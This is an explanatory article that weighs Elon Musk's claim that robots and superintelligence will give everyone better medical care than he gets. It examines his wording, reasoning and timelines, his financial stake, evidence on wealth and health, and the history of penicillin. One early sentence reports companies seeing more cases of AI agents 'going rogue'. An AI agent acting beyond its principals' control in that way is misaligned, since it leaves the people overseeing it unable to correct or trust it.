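# Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence will give everyone better healthcare than he gets

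## What did Musk say at the White House?

On 29 September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told reporters outside the White House that with robots and superintelligence, everyone in the world can have better medical care than he gets. Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. There is no general agreement that any system in public use in 2026 qualifies, so Musk was forecasting what machines that may not exist yet could do. He has a stake in the forecast because Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, and his social media platform X has its own AI model, Grok.

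The forecast is ambitious, since Musk is one of the richest people in the world. People already ask chatbots about their symptoms, and doctors use AI to help with diagnosis. Evidence from these uses cannot settle what a superintelligence would do for patients, but it can make the steps in Musk's reasoning more or less plausible. Assessing those steps requires care about what he said, because press reports from that day differ.

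### The lunch and the briefing

Musk spoke after a lunch that President Donald Trump gave for technology executives. Musk was at Trump's left and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was at his right (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026). The guests included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson also came. Nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders attended, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

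These people disagreed about AI. Earlier that month Amodei had called on the leading firms to slow down. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also asked for time for safety measures to catch up, as companies reported more cases of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) going rogue. Huang and Zuckerberg had played down such worries, and Trump promised that day never to "stifle" the technology. Musk's cheerful forecast about medicine is consistent with his recent call for caution, because he called the good outcome the most likely one, not a certain one.

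The briefing took place outside the West Wing, where an agency photograph in Hilotin's *Elon Musk* shows Musk with Trump, Zuckerberg, Johnson and others. The questions ranged from hacking to a voluntary accord on reviewing AI systems, which Trump and the company leaders had just signed and which Trump called "morally binding". Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), a transcript that tallies each speaker's words and time, records 6,215 words over about 32 minutes, 57 per cent of them Trump's. Musk spoke 294 words in 94 seconds, the most of any executive and eight more than Zuckerberg. Amodei spoke for 36 seconds.

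Before Musk spoke, a reporter asked what a bad actor could do with the technology. Trump answered with what "a good actor" could do in medicine, where he said people were already finding "medical solutions that are incredible". Musk spoke for a minute and a half at a crowded press event, and it would be unfair to hold every word to the standard of a written argument. Still, changing a word or two would change his claim considerably.

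### The wording

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, Musk began with "the positive benefits of AI, or SI, pardon me". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the name Trump gave to all AI that day, and someone nearby supplied the full word. Musk then said that "by FAR the most likely outcome" was an "AGE OF ABUNDANCE" (the capitals come from Kanchwala, in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). In that age people would have a "universal HIGH income", Musk's phrase for a future in which machines produce so much that everyone lives well. This would be more than a universal basic income, which is usually a regular payment large enough to cover basic needs.

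He then turned to medicine. "When you have robots, and you have superintelligence", he said, the result is that "everyone in the world can have better medical care than anyone here, including me". Hilotin also quotes his next sentence: "And wouldn't that be wonderful?"

Musk's medical claim depends on robots and superintelligence both existing. He introduced that condition with "when" rather than "if", so he took their arrival for granted, at least in this sentence. Read literally, his words "it means that" imply that the machines' existence is enough to bring about better care for everyone. He applied "most likely" to the age of abundance and attached no probability to the medical claim itself.

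The word "can" is more ambiguous. Musk may have meant only that the technology would make such care possible, just as everyone in the world can have clean water because engineers know how to supply it, even though many people go without. In that case, he could be right even if half the population never saw a robot doctor. But in ordinary speech, telling people that they can have something suggests that they will be able to get it. That is a much larger claim, because it also depends on prices, governments and supply. Musk had referred to an age of abundance a moment earlier, which suggests that he meant the larger claim, though his words fit either.

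In the remarks that the press reported, Musk also gave no date and did not say who would pay or what would make the care better, whether longer lives, fewer mistakes or shorter waits. "Anyone here" included a president, the Speaker of the House, the heads of some of the world's largest companies and a crowd of reporters, and Musk named himself as the benchmark. He did not say whether he was comparing future patients' care with the care such people get in 2026 or with the care they will be getting by then.

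### How the headlines changed the claim

The most visible change in the headlines was from "can" to "will". Stanciuc's headline says AI will give "you" better healthcare than Musk gets, which turns a statement about what is possible for the world into a promise to the reader, though the article quotes Musk correctly a few paragraphs later. Kanchwala's headline makes a similar change about incomes. It begins with the "most likely outcome" but ends by saying AI "will bring" a universal high income.

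Puri (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare*, keeps the caution with "could", but the headline continues "Than Billionaires", whereas Musk had spoken of the people around him. A caption in the article refers to "today's wealthiest". Kanchwala paraphrases Musk as comparing everyone's future care with what anyone "in the room" enjoys "now". The group was standing outdoors, but that slip is harmless. The added "now" matters more because, like "today's" in the caption, it specifies which year's care the forecast has to beat, which Musk left open.

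All four headlines leave out robots, even Hilotin's, which otherwise stays close to Musk's tone with "could usher in". This omission probably distorts the claim the most. An AI system without a body can interpret test results or suggest a drug, but it cannot take out an appendix, set a bone or turn a patient in bed. Good evidence about diagnosis would strongly support Musk's forecast if it relied on AI alone, but the forecast also depends on robots that can do the physical work of medicine safely and in enormous numbers.

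Musk said "everyone in the world", so his forecast has to hold just as much for a village that has no clinic. That scale is also easy to miss, because a headline that addresses "you" invites readers in the United States to compare the forecast with American hospitals and insurance.

### The reporter's objection

Just after Musk finished, a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." The objection was that even if superintelligence improves medicine, people who have lost their income to it may be unable to get that care.

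"Well, jobs are going to change," Musk replied. "Jobs have always changed." He gave the example of "computer," which was an occupation before electronic machines, when buildings full of people did calculations by hand, such as working out interest for banks. Musk doubted that anyone was "pining to go back" to that work. Kanchwala reports that he expected roles to evolve and cited Trump as saying that unemployment had not risen and demand for workers was strong.

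Human computing disappeared as an occupation without lasting regret, which gives some support to the idea that people find other work. But it doesn't explain how someone who is out of work, for a year or for good, would get treatment. It is also a single occupation, whereas Musk was forecasting machines that outdo people at nearly everything. He could have replied that if everyone receives a high income whether or not they work, losing a job need not mean losing medical care. He had mentioned that income at most about a minute earlier, but in the reported exchange he did not connect it to medical care.

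### One name for two things

Musk said "pardon me" in deference to a decision that was only hours old. Near the start of the briefing, a reporter had asked who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime, and Trump had cut in, "It's not AI, it's SI." *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), an executive order that appeared online at 5.17 that afternoon, Washington time, requires federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents where they used to write "artificial intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats the order as separate from the accord that the executives signed.

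Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already counts as artificial intelligence, so only the name changes. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, including chatbots and programs that mark suspicious spots on X-rays. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which put the deadline in late November. Giella, writing on 6 December, still gives the existing definition.

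Not everyone has dropped the old term. Trump has called people who keep it "the enemy", but California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using it, and some federal departments use both names on the same page. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress from California, proposed preserving the older distinction. He predicted that Congress will use "SI" only for a system that has reached or nearly reached the "high bar" of superintelligence.

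"Superintelligence" now covers both the chatbot on a person's phone and a machine that may not exist yet. Musk very probably meant the word in its ordinary sense, not the government's new one. The phrase "when you have" refers to the future, and so does the talk of a coming age of abundance. In the government's sense, his condition was already met when he spoke, because the world has robots and plenty of software that makes recommendations, so he would have been saying that everyone can have better care than his today. The risk is that a listener who hears that "SI" will outdo the best doctors will take it as a description of the SI already on sale.

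People who consult AI about their health in 2026 mostly use language models, the AI systems that chatbots run on. A language model learns from large amounts of text and then answers questions and carries out tasks in words. Researchers often measure its medical ability with a case test, in which the model, and sometimes a group of doctors, diagnoses patients from written descriptions. Case tests are quick and allow a direct comparison between model and doctor, but no one receives any treatment. To learn whether patients benefit, researchers need a randomised trial, in which they assign people by chance to the new form of care or to a comparison group. If the groups are large enough, a difference in how they fare is probably due to the care. A model can diagnose every written case correctly and still not help patients in a trial, for instance because their doctors ignore its advice or the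 disease has no good treatment.

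## What reasons has he given?

At the White House, Musk gave his reasoning in one sentence, saying that robots and superintelligence would lead to better care for everyone. He made a fuller case in a *Moonshots* podcast interview released on 6 January 2026. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he argued that the best care is rare because good doctors are scarce and make mistakes, and that robots will soon outperform and outnumber the best surgeons.

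The hosts were Peter Diamandis, who trained as a doctor, and Dave Blundin, who invests in technology companies. Diamandis is even more hopeful about AI than Musk, and he supplied two of the main steps in the argument.

### Scarce doctors and shared experience

Musk brought up medicine without being asked, in a conversation about how people would live once machines did their jobs. He offered to describe "some of the good things" and began with the "shortage of doctors and great surgeons". He said that it takes a very long time to become a good doctor, and that medical knowledge changes so quickly that even good doctors struggle to keep up. He added that doctors are short of time and make mistakes.

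Scarcity keeps most people from getting the best care, so ending it would help billions of patients. But that alone is no reason to expect better care than Musk's, since he can already see almost any surgeon he likes. That part of his claim depends on the point that surgeons make mistakes, even when treating rich patients. Musk has said that he needed neck surgery three times because the first two operations went wrong.

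Diamandis added that robot surgeons would have more experience than human ones. He said the main thing to ask a surgeon is how many times they have done the operation. Robots with a shared memory could each draw on every operation any of them had done, and none would come to work after too much coffee or a fight with a spouse. A thousand robots doing three operations a day would pass a million cases within a year, far more than a human surgeon sees in a lifetime. Musk agreed and added "extreme precision" as another advantage.

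This is a good reason to think robots could eventually learn faster than people. But they would still have to find out how each patient fared, which takes months or years after many operations. And unlike one surgeon's bad habit, a fault in the robots' shared software could harm patients in many countries before anyone noticed.

Musk does not seem to expect doctors and robots to work side by side for long. He agreed that medical school was now "pointless", except perhaps for social reasons. In January he also drew a harsher lesson from the human computers than he later did at the White House. He said that one laptop with a spreadsheet can outperform a skyscraper full of clerks, and that a spreadsheet in which people worked out even a few cells by hand could not compete with a fully automatic one. If medicine is like that, a doctor who checks the machine's work only adds delay and errors.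 The comparison holds only if the machine is about as reliable at medicine as a spreadsheet is at arithmetic.

### Three exponentials

When Diamandis asked how long it would take Optimus to become a better surgeon than the best humans, Musk answered, "Three years." He reasoned that a humanoid robot's usefulness depends on AI software, AI chips and "electromechanical dexterity" (roughly, how well its hands work). He said that each was improving exponentially and that the three multiply. If each doubled every year, their product would grow eightfold a year and be 512 times as large after three years. Musk added that robots would eventually build more robots, though he conceded that this was "not right now". He called the combination a "recursive multiplicable triple exponential".

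The name makes the growth sound more exotic than it is. If the three factors grow as e^(at), e^(bt) and e^(ct), their product grows as e^((a+b+c)t), which is an ordinary exponential with a higher growth rate. A bigger problem is that a large product does not guarantee a good surgeon, because surgery requires a minimum level of each ability. A robot that cannot feel how hard it is pulling on a stitch may tear the tissue, however well it reasons.

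Musk has also explained why exponential growth tends not to last. In the *Moonshots* episode of 17 March 2026, he described progress in AI as a series of S-shaped curves. Progress from each breakthrough starts slowly, speeds up until "it looks like it's just going to go to infinity", and then slows until the next one. On that account, fast progress in one year is a poor guide to how capable robots will be three years later, unless new breakthroughs keep arriving on time. He evidently thinks they will, since in January he expected AI to improve about tenfold a year "for the foreseeable future".

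### Why care would become cheap and plentiful

It was also Diamandis who said that the cost of a robot surgeon would amount to "capex and electricity". Capex, or capital expenditure, is what a business spends on equipment. A robot has no salary to pay, so after the purchase each operation should cost little beyond power, maintenance and supplies. Diamandis added that the robot would work just as well in Zimbabwe or in villages throughout Africa. Musk did not dispute any of this.

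Musk's argument was about the whole economy. He said prices will fall if the output of goods and services grows faster than the money supply. In March he predicted that the economy would be more than ten times its present size in ten years, barring something like a third world war. That would require growth of about 26 per cent a year, whereas the world economy has usually grown by around 3 per cent.

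Even if Musk is right about prices in general, incomes could fall with them, leaving surgery no easier to afford. He therefore needs Diamandis's more specific point about the cost of care. But in the same interview, Musk called electricity generation "the limiting factor" for AI for at least the next two years. Electricity is one of the two costs Diamandis expected to remain, and a shortage would raise its price. Musk answered that humanoid robots would eventually help build the power supply.

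Blundin asked who would get the first 10,000 robot surgeons. Musk replied that people don't understand how many robots there will be. When Diamandis mentioned a forecast of 10 billion by 2040, Musk called it a "low number". According to ifeng's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's annual meeting, the company's production line in Fremont, California, has a target capacity of one million robots a year. If Tesla made a million in 2028 and doubled output every year after that, it would have made about 8.2 billion by the end of 2040, far more than medicine would need. Still, Musk expected robots to take about five years to go from scarce to plentiful, and he did not say who would be treated first.

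### How the claim changed

Musk had been making versions of this claim for about a year before he spoke at the White House. On a call with Tesla's investors, apparently in October 2025, he said that Optimus would be "an incredible surgeon". ForkLog, a technology news site, reported that he expected robots and self-driving to give everyone access to the best medical care. On 14 November he told the investor Ron Baron that Optimus would have "frankly superhuman" precision and could perform any medical procedure, perhaps including some too difficult for people. This would be "available to anyone", according to *Elon Musk says Tesla robot will perform ‘superhuman’ surgeries* in Becker's Hospital Review.

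In a January interview, Musk said that people would have "access to medical care that is better than what the president receives right now". Later in the interview he said that within five years everyone might have better care than "anyone has today". In March he said the care would be better than that of "the richest person on Earth", who he said was "allegedly" him, though he thought that some heads of state were richer. At the White House he said it would be better than that of "anyone here, including me".

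Musk's January wording is clearer than the White House version in two ways. By saying "right now" and "today", he compared future care with the care people were getting when he spoke, not with what the rich will be getting by then. "Will have access" is also a stronger claim than "can have". The September sentence may have been a shorter version of the same forecast, but Musk did not repeat its wording, so this is only a reasonable guess.

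At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, he went beyond better care and talked about curing disease. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti quoted him as saying that superintelligence could deal with almost all human diseases in any favourable scenario, and that he thought such a scenario was the most likely. The quotation appears in Russian in *Маск заявил, что в будущем ИИ сможет помочь вылечить все болезни* (2026), so his English words may have differed slightly. This claim relies on AI to make medical discoveries, because even a perfect surgeon cannot help someone whose disease has no treatment.

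In January he argued that ageing, a very hard problem, is "extremely solvable". He said that nobody has an old left arm and a young right arm, so some clock must be keeping the body in step, and that people would live longer if they changed the body's program. The inference is weak. Two tyres fitted to a car on the same day will wear out at about the same time without any clock. The whole body doesn't keep in step either, since the ovaries usually stop working decades before the heart.

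### Four premises

Musk never set his argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Machines will make better medical decisions than the best doctors.
2. Machines will have hands good enough to carry out the treatment.
3. Care from these machines will be very cheap.
4. That care will reach everyone.

Musk expects AI to take over work with information first, and says that people will need humanoid robots "to shape atoms".

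When a woman's labour stops in a remote village because the baby is stuck, an AI system has to recognise the danger and choose a caesarean, or even a highly skilled surgeon or robot may do the wrong thing. If it chooses correctly but no machine or person can operate, she is no better off. If the operation costs more than she or her government can pay, robot surgeons will mostly treat people who already have good doctors. And a low price will not help her if the nearest robot is two days away, has no power or isn't allowed to operate. Many cheap treatments don't reach the people who need them. Oral rehydration salts, for example, cost very little, but many children with severe diarrhoea still don't get them.

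So if any one premise is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, although some of the benefit may remain. An AI that diagnosed brilliantly but could not operate would still help many people who only need the right drug. Musk, however, made no exception for surgery. If "can have" meant only that such care would be possible, he would not need the fourth premise, but the access he promised in January requires it.

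The premises also support one another. A superintelligence might design better robot hands and cheaper factories, so if the first premise comes true, the second and third become more likely. This is probably Musk's best reason for confidence. Even so, the doubts about each premise compound. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the first premise a four in five chance, and each of the three later ones the same chance if those before it hold. The conclusion then has a probability of about 41 per cent. If each chance is nine in ten, the probability is about 66 per cent.

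All of this assumes that superintelligence does what people want. Musk acknowledged this in January, when he described a world of plentiful robots "assuming we're in a benign scenario". In March he put the chance of a great future at about 80 per cent, "maybe more". That figure implies that his medical forecast is not much more than 80 per cent likely, and less likely if any of the four premises is in doubt.

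He has also said he decided to be more optimistic, partly under Diamandis's influence, because being "an optimist and wrong" makes for a better life than being "a pessimist and right". This is a reason to be somewhat less confident in his forecasts, though it may be sensible advice about mood.

### When does he expect it?

Musk's dates for AI have been early, and at least one has slipped. *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink* (2024), a summary of his March 2024 interview with Diamandis, reports that he gave even odds that AI would be better than any individual human by the end of 2025. In the January 2026 interview, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities across the board, during 2026. His date for AI exceeding all humans combined has hardly moved. In 2024 he expected it by 2029 or 2030, and in January 2026 he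 was "confident" of 2030.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has said that AI is moving faster than he expected, and for that reason he distrusts anyone's dates. According to Fortune, he thinks no technology expert can know whether AI will replace workers in one year or ten. If Gates is right, Musk could still be right about 2030, but he has no good reason to be confident.

Musk's medical claim may not require full superintelligence. An AI that was better than the best doctors at medicine but mediocre at everything else would satisfy the first premise.

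The date for robot surgeons looks harder to meet. In the January interview, Musk said three years "at scale", by which time there would probably be more great robot surgeons than there are human surgeons on Earth. He allowed a fourth year as a margin. The hosts seem to have recorded the interview on 22 December 2025, since Blundin proposed to come back "one year from today, December 22". Three years from then is the end of 2028, though Fortune reported the date as 2030.

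At the December 2026 meeting, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making useful Optimus robots at scale around the last quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). ifeng reported that the first outside customers would mostly use them for dangerous or repetitive industrial work. That leaves about a year for the robots to go from industrial work to the best surgery in the world. An expert told The Independent that Musk was "too optimistic", because robots would need years of comparative testing before they could work on people. Faster chips would shorten that testing only a little, since it takes two years to find out how patients are doing two years after an operation.

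### Musk's financial interest

Musk stands to gain if people believe this forecast. In March he said that his fortune is mostly stakes in the companies he built, so it rises and falls with investors' expectations of them. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he has promised Tesla's Optimus robots will one day make up 80 per cent of the company's value, though it still made its money from selling cars. Tesla delivered 418,200 cars in the previous quarter, slightly fewer than analysts expected. In December he said the robots could eventually bring in 80 per cent of Tesla's revenue, rather than value. He also has a stake in Grok through SpaceX, which merged with Grok's developer, xAI.

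He made several versions of the claim to investors, on the October call, at Baron's conference and at the annual meeting. Baron introduced him in November by saying nobody had changed the audience's lives more, "especially" financially, according to The Singju Post's transcript.

None of this refutes the argument, because whether robot hands become good enough for surgery does not depend on who profits from them. Musk's financial interest may even result from his belief, since someone who sincerely expected robot surgeons would have good reason to build a company around them. He also sees prototypes that outsiders do not.

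His financial interest matters most where his word is the main evidence. Anyone can check whether surgeons are scarce, but he offered no trial or test result to support "three years", so that figure deserves little weight. His interest may also have influenced his decision to centre the argument on Optimus. Better surgery for everyone could come from specialised devices that look nothing like Optimus. He cited one himself, the laser used in LASIK eye surgery, as an example of automation that already works.

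## What care does Musk get, and what would be better?

Musk has said little in public about his own medical care, apart from his neck operations, which he cites as evidence that even the richest patients get flawed treatment. If he is right, the standard he set at the White House is lower than it sounds, because a machine could beat it simply by doing an operation properly the first time.

### Three operations on one neck

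Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that he hurt his neck throwing a 350-pound sumo wrestler at his 42nd birthday party in 2013. He "blew out a disc at the base of" his neck, according to ComingSoon's *Why Does Elon Musk Have a Neck Scar?*. Discs are the cushions between the vertebrae, the bones of the spine.

In 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had an artificial disc between the fifth and sixth vertebrae of his neck (C5-C6). The first operation had left a bone spur "sticking into my spinal cord", and a second "took care of it". *Elon Musk Has a Scar on His Neck That Many Are Noticing* (2023) quotes the post, which Sportskeeda dates to 17 October. Musk also recommended checking doctors on Yelp or other review sites, because "effectiveness varies widely".

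By March 2026 he was saying that he had had three operations and that the first two "were done wrong". Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 he mentioned a titanium plate holding his C5 and C6 vertebrae together, and according to Sportskeeda, in August he wrote that a scan had shown his "C5/C6 fusion is solid". In April 2024 he recommended disc replacement to people with severe neck or back pain, calling it a "game-changer" that had cut his own pain from between 7 and 9 out of 10 to between 1 and 4. A fusion joins two vertebrae so that they no longer move, whereas an artificial disc is meant to keep them moving, so the same joint can't have both at once. A third operation might explain some of the inconsistency, but he did not say in these posts which operation did what.

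In the March *Moonshots* interview, Musk brought up the failed operations just after saying that everyone on Earth would get better care than the richest person. He used the same example in August. K-News, a news site in Kyrgyzstan, reported him as saying that robots would perform surgery at a level that even the richest people cannot get today. He said Optimus was on its way from "bring me a beer" to "operate on my spine".

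Musk had already explained in November 2025 why wealth does not protect patients like him. *Tesla robot will perform ‘superhuman’ surgeries, Elon Musk says*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, quotes him as saying that "Money doesn't solve it" because there are few great doctors and surgeons and "they don't grow on trees". A rich patient can outbid others for a good surgeon but may not be able to tell which one is best. Musk was recommending Yelp despite his wealth, which suggests how hard it is to tell.

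This is a fair point, though it rests on one patient's account, without the surgeons' side. Spinal operations sometimes fail even when the surgeon does everything right, so a bad result doesn't prove a mistake. Still, leaving a spur pressing on the spinal cord sounds like something a better operation would have avoided. If so, Musk's care could have been better, but his story isn't evidence that a robot would have improved it.

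### Would a perfect surgeon have helped?

It is also unclear whether disc replacement is a good treatment. Musk's 2024 recommendation had more than 50 million views within about a week. In response, five Australian researchers wrote in *Elon Musk says 'disk replacement' worked for him* (Ferreira, Lin and colleagues, 2024) that they knew of no clinical trial comparing disc replacement for neck pain with non-surgical treatment or no treatment.

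They knew of one such trial for low back pain. Disc replacement did slightly better than an intensive rehabilitation programme after two years and after eight. But 26 of the 77 surgical patients had a complication within two years. One of them lost a leg after an artery was damaged during a repeat operation.

Most of the evidence for artificial discs comes from comparisons with fusion. Neck patients may recover and return to work sooner with a disc, and back patients may get slightly more pain relief. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that comparisons with non-surgical care provide little support for fusion itself. Doing better than fusion therefore doesn't show that either operation is worth having.

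Musk's own case may be different, because surgeons often operate on a compressed spinal cord to stop the damage from getting worse rather than to relieve pain, and the missing trials on neck pain would not tell them whether to do that. For many other patients, the most useful improvement might be a better decision about whether to operate. A robot that put in every disc flawlessly would not help with that decision. A superintelligence could not find the answer by reading all the research on disc replacement if nobody has done the trial, though it might persuade someone to run one.

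### How much health does money buy?

If money bought a great deal of health through medicine, giving everyone Musk's care would be an enormous gain, and beating it would be hard. The best-known American figures come from *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States, 2001–2014*, which Raj Chetty and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2016. They linked tax records to Social Security death records, covering 1.4 billion person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). They estimated how long people who had reached 40 could expect to live, adjusting for race and ethnicity.

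Men in the top 1 per cent of incomes could expect to live to 87.3 and men in the bottom 1 per cent to 72.7, a gap of 14.6 years. For women the gap was 10.1 years.

*Association between wealth and mortality in the United States and Europe* (Machado, Kyriopoulos and colleagues, 2025), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, looked at wealth instead of income. It used surveys from 2010 to 2022 to follow 73,838 people aged 50 to 85 in the United States and 16 European countries, and divided them into four equal groups by wealth within each country and age group. Over a median of ten years, 13,802 of them died. After adjustment for age, sex, education, smoking, existing illness and a few other factors, the death rate was 40 per cent lower in the richest quarter than in the poorest.

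The richest quarter of older Americans seemed to survive about as well as the poorest quarter in northern and western Europe. So if Musk had promised everyone the lifespan of a well-off American, millions of Europeans with little money would already have roughly that. However, neither study has separate results for billionaires. Someone in the richest quarter of older Americans may have a house and a decent pension, and even in the top 1 per cent, most people are far poorer than Musk.

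Medical care doesn't explain all of these gaps. Poorer people are more likely to smoke, do dangerous work and live with polluted air, and illness can also make people poor by stopping them from working. Machado and colleagues adjusted for current smoking and existing long-term conditions, but this would not remove the effects of, say, having smoked for thirty years and then quit.

Chetty's team found that life expectancy among the poorest quarter of Americans differed by about 4.5 years between the areas where it was highest and lowest. These differences correlated with smoking rates and other health behaviours, but not significantly with the team's measures of access to medical care. Comparisons between places can mislead, and the measures were crude, but if care were the main reason for the gap, we would expect a clearer pattern.

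Lotteries provide a better test because they give people money at random. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini et al., 2016) studied Swedish lottery players and found no evidence that winning more money made adults live longer. It could rule out an effect on ten-year mortality even one-sixth as large as the ordinary association between wealth and death would suggest. Sweden gives everyone access to care, so a prize there buys less extra medicine than it would in Texas. Still, the result suggests that much of the association comes from something other than what money buys in adulthood.

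According to SciTechDaily, Machado drew a similar conclusion about policy, saying that achieving better outcomes is "not necessarily about spending more". *Wealthiest Americans Have the Same Survival Odds as the Poorest in Europe*, a summary from SHARE-ERIC, the organisation behind the European survey, goes further, suggesting that reducing economic inequality might be among the most powerful health measures open to Americans. That may be true, but the study only observed who died, so it cannot show what would happen if a government redistributed money.

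### What extra attention buys

Rich Americans can buy more of a doctor's time. In concierge medicine, patients pay a regular fee, often thousands of dollars a year, to a doctor who takes on fewer patients. They get longer appointments, quick access and sometimes a mobile number to call at night. Musk has not said whether he has such a doctor.

In *On Resource Allocation in Health Care* (2023), Adam Leive, Guy David and Molly Candon studied what happened when American patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, joined concierge practices. They found that total spending on these patients' care rose by 30 to 50 per cent, with no average effect on mortality. The patients may have benefited in other ways, such as being able to reach their doctor more easily, and a few years is a short time in which to detect an effect on lifespan.

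Musk seems to have similar doubts about extra testing. When Diamandis invited him to Fountain Life, a diagnostics company Diamandis co-founded, Musk replied that he understood you could get all sorts of scans, "but, like, what do you do with that?" It's a good question, because a scan can catch a cancer early, but it can also find a harmless lump that leads to a biopsy and weeks of worry.

Doctors may even treat important patients worse. The psychiatrist Walter Weintraub named this "VIP syndrome" in 1964, after seeing influential patients do badly in a psychiatric hospital. The usual explanation is that doctors depart from their routine. They may order a test because the patient wants it, skip an embarrassing examination, or let the most senior professor do a procedure that a younger colleague does every day. Michael Jackson's death in 2009 is an extreme case. His personal doctor had been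 giving him propofol, a surgical anaesthetic, at home to help him sleep. An ordinary patient with insomnia would have struggled to get that.

Much of the evidence for VIP syndrome consists of stories like this one, and people are more likely to remember famous patients who died than those who recovered. *How Power Shapes Behavior* (2024), by Stephen Schwab and Manasvini Singh, is a more systematic study of about 1.5 million visits to emergency departments in the US military. Patients there see whichever doctor is available, so the study could compare similar patients who did or didn't outrank their doctor. Doctors put more effort into the patients who outranked them, and those patients had better outcomes. Unlike Musk, military patients can't hire a doctor who depends on them for a living. But the study makes it unlikely that status usually harms patients. Musk's care is probably better than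 most people's, though by less than his wealth would suggest.

### Whose care, and in which year?

Whether everyone could have better care than Musk also depends on which year's care is used for comparison. Future care for everyone would have to be better than the care Musk gets in 2026 under a fixed standard, or better than the care the richest people get at that future time under a moving standard.

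Taken literally, the moving standard is impossible to meet, because "everyone in the world" includes Musk, and he can't get better care than he is getting at the same moment. At most, everyone could get care as good as his. This is a reason to read him as meaning the fixed standard, as his January wording also suggests.

The care people receive also differs from the health they achieve. Suppose that in 2040 a farm worker in Malawi has a bone spur pressing on her spinal cord, and a robot removes it safely in one operation. By Musk's account, that is better than the care he got, so for her the claim is true on the fixed standard. But if rich people with the same problem can by then take a drug that dissolves the spur instead of having surgery, her care is worse than theirs, and the claim is false even on the weaker version of the moving standard. And if she has spent decades breathing smoke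 from a cooking fire, she may still die younger than Musk, however good her surgery was.

Musk said "medical care", so it would be unfair to treat his claim as a promise of equal health. But people want care mainly because they want to be well, and a listener could easily think he was promising longer life.

### A banker's abscess and a president's son

History makes the fixed standard look more reasonable, even though the benchmark is one of the richest people alive. Nathan Rothschild, the London banker, was probably the richest man in the world when he travelled to Frankfurt in 1836 for his son's wedding. He had an abscess on his back, and doctors opened it, but the infection spread and he died that July, aged 58. The historian David Landes used the case in *The Wealth and Poverty of Nations* (1998) to show how much medicine has improved, since antibiotics could probably cure an ordinary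 patient today.

Political power did not help much either. In the summer of 1924 Calvin Coolidge Jr., the 16-year-old son of the US president, played tennis at the White House without socks and got a blister on his toe. Bacteria entered his blood through the blister, and he died about a week later. His father could call on any doctor in the country, but none of them had a drug that could cure the infection.

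Twelve years later, in 1936, another president's son, Franklin D. Roosevelt Jr., recovered from a severe streptococcal throat infection after treatment with one of the new sulfa drugs. These were the first widely used medicines that could stop such infections inside the body. They became cheap quickly because chemists had known the active ingredient, sulfanilamide, since 1908 and the patent on it had expired, so any manufacturer could sell it. That freedom also let an American company sell the drug in 1937 dissolved in a poisonous liquid, without testing the mixture on animals. It killed about 100 people, many of them children.

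Penicillin was harder to make. Alexander Fleming noticed its effect on bacteria in 1928, but a team in Oxford didn't give it to a seriously ill patient, a policeman called Albert Alexander, until 1941. The team had so little of the drug that they were recovering it from his urine. He improved for several days, but died after the supply ran out.

Penicillin became cheap largely because of changes in manufacturing. Researchers in Peoria, Illinois, found that the mould grew better in corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, and they got a more productive strain from a mouldy melon. Companies learned to grow it in deep tanks instead of shallow dishes. The US government paid for much of the work and got competing companies to share results, because it wanted the drug for wounded soldiers. The price fell from about $20 a dose in 1943 to about 55 cents in 1946, and American pharmacies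 were selling penicillin to the public from 1945. That was only four years after Alexander died, but 17 years after Fleming's discovery and more than a century after Rothschild died.

So a factory worker with an infected cut in 1950 could get better treatment for it than the richest man of 1836. The worker might have waited all morning for an injection, while Rothschild had doctors at his bedside, but the injection worked. This is the strongest historical support for Musk's forecast. Ordinary people can get better care than the rich once had without becoming as rich, as long as someone finds a better treatment and a cheap way to make it.

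Antibiotics still don't reach everyone who needs them. Ramanan Laxminarayan and colleagues estimated in *Access to Effective Antimicrobials* (2016) that providing antibiotics to all who need them could prevent about 445,000 pneumonia deaths a year among children under five. A child who dies for lack of an antibiotic has not had better care than Rothschild did. People passed his standard for infections in the 1940s on the weaker reading of "can have", but after 190 years they still haven't on the stronger one, which requires that everyone gets the treatment.

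Musk hopes that surgery will become cheap the way penicillin did. Great surgeons don't grow on trees, he said, "But now they all get built in factories." Surgery has been hard to make cheap because each operation needs hours of a skilled person's time, and a good enough robot would change that. But surgery would still be harder to deliver than penicillin. A nurse can carry a day's supply of penicillin in a bag and give an injection in a minute, while a robot surgeon would need a clean room, electricity, anaesthesia, and a person or another robot to look after the patient overnight.

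## Can AI diagnose better than doctors?

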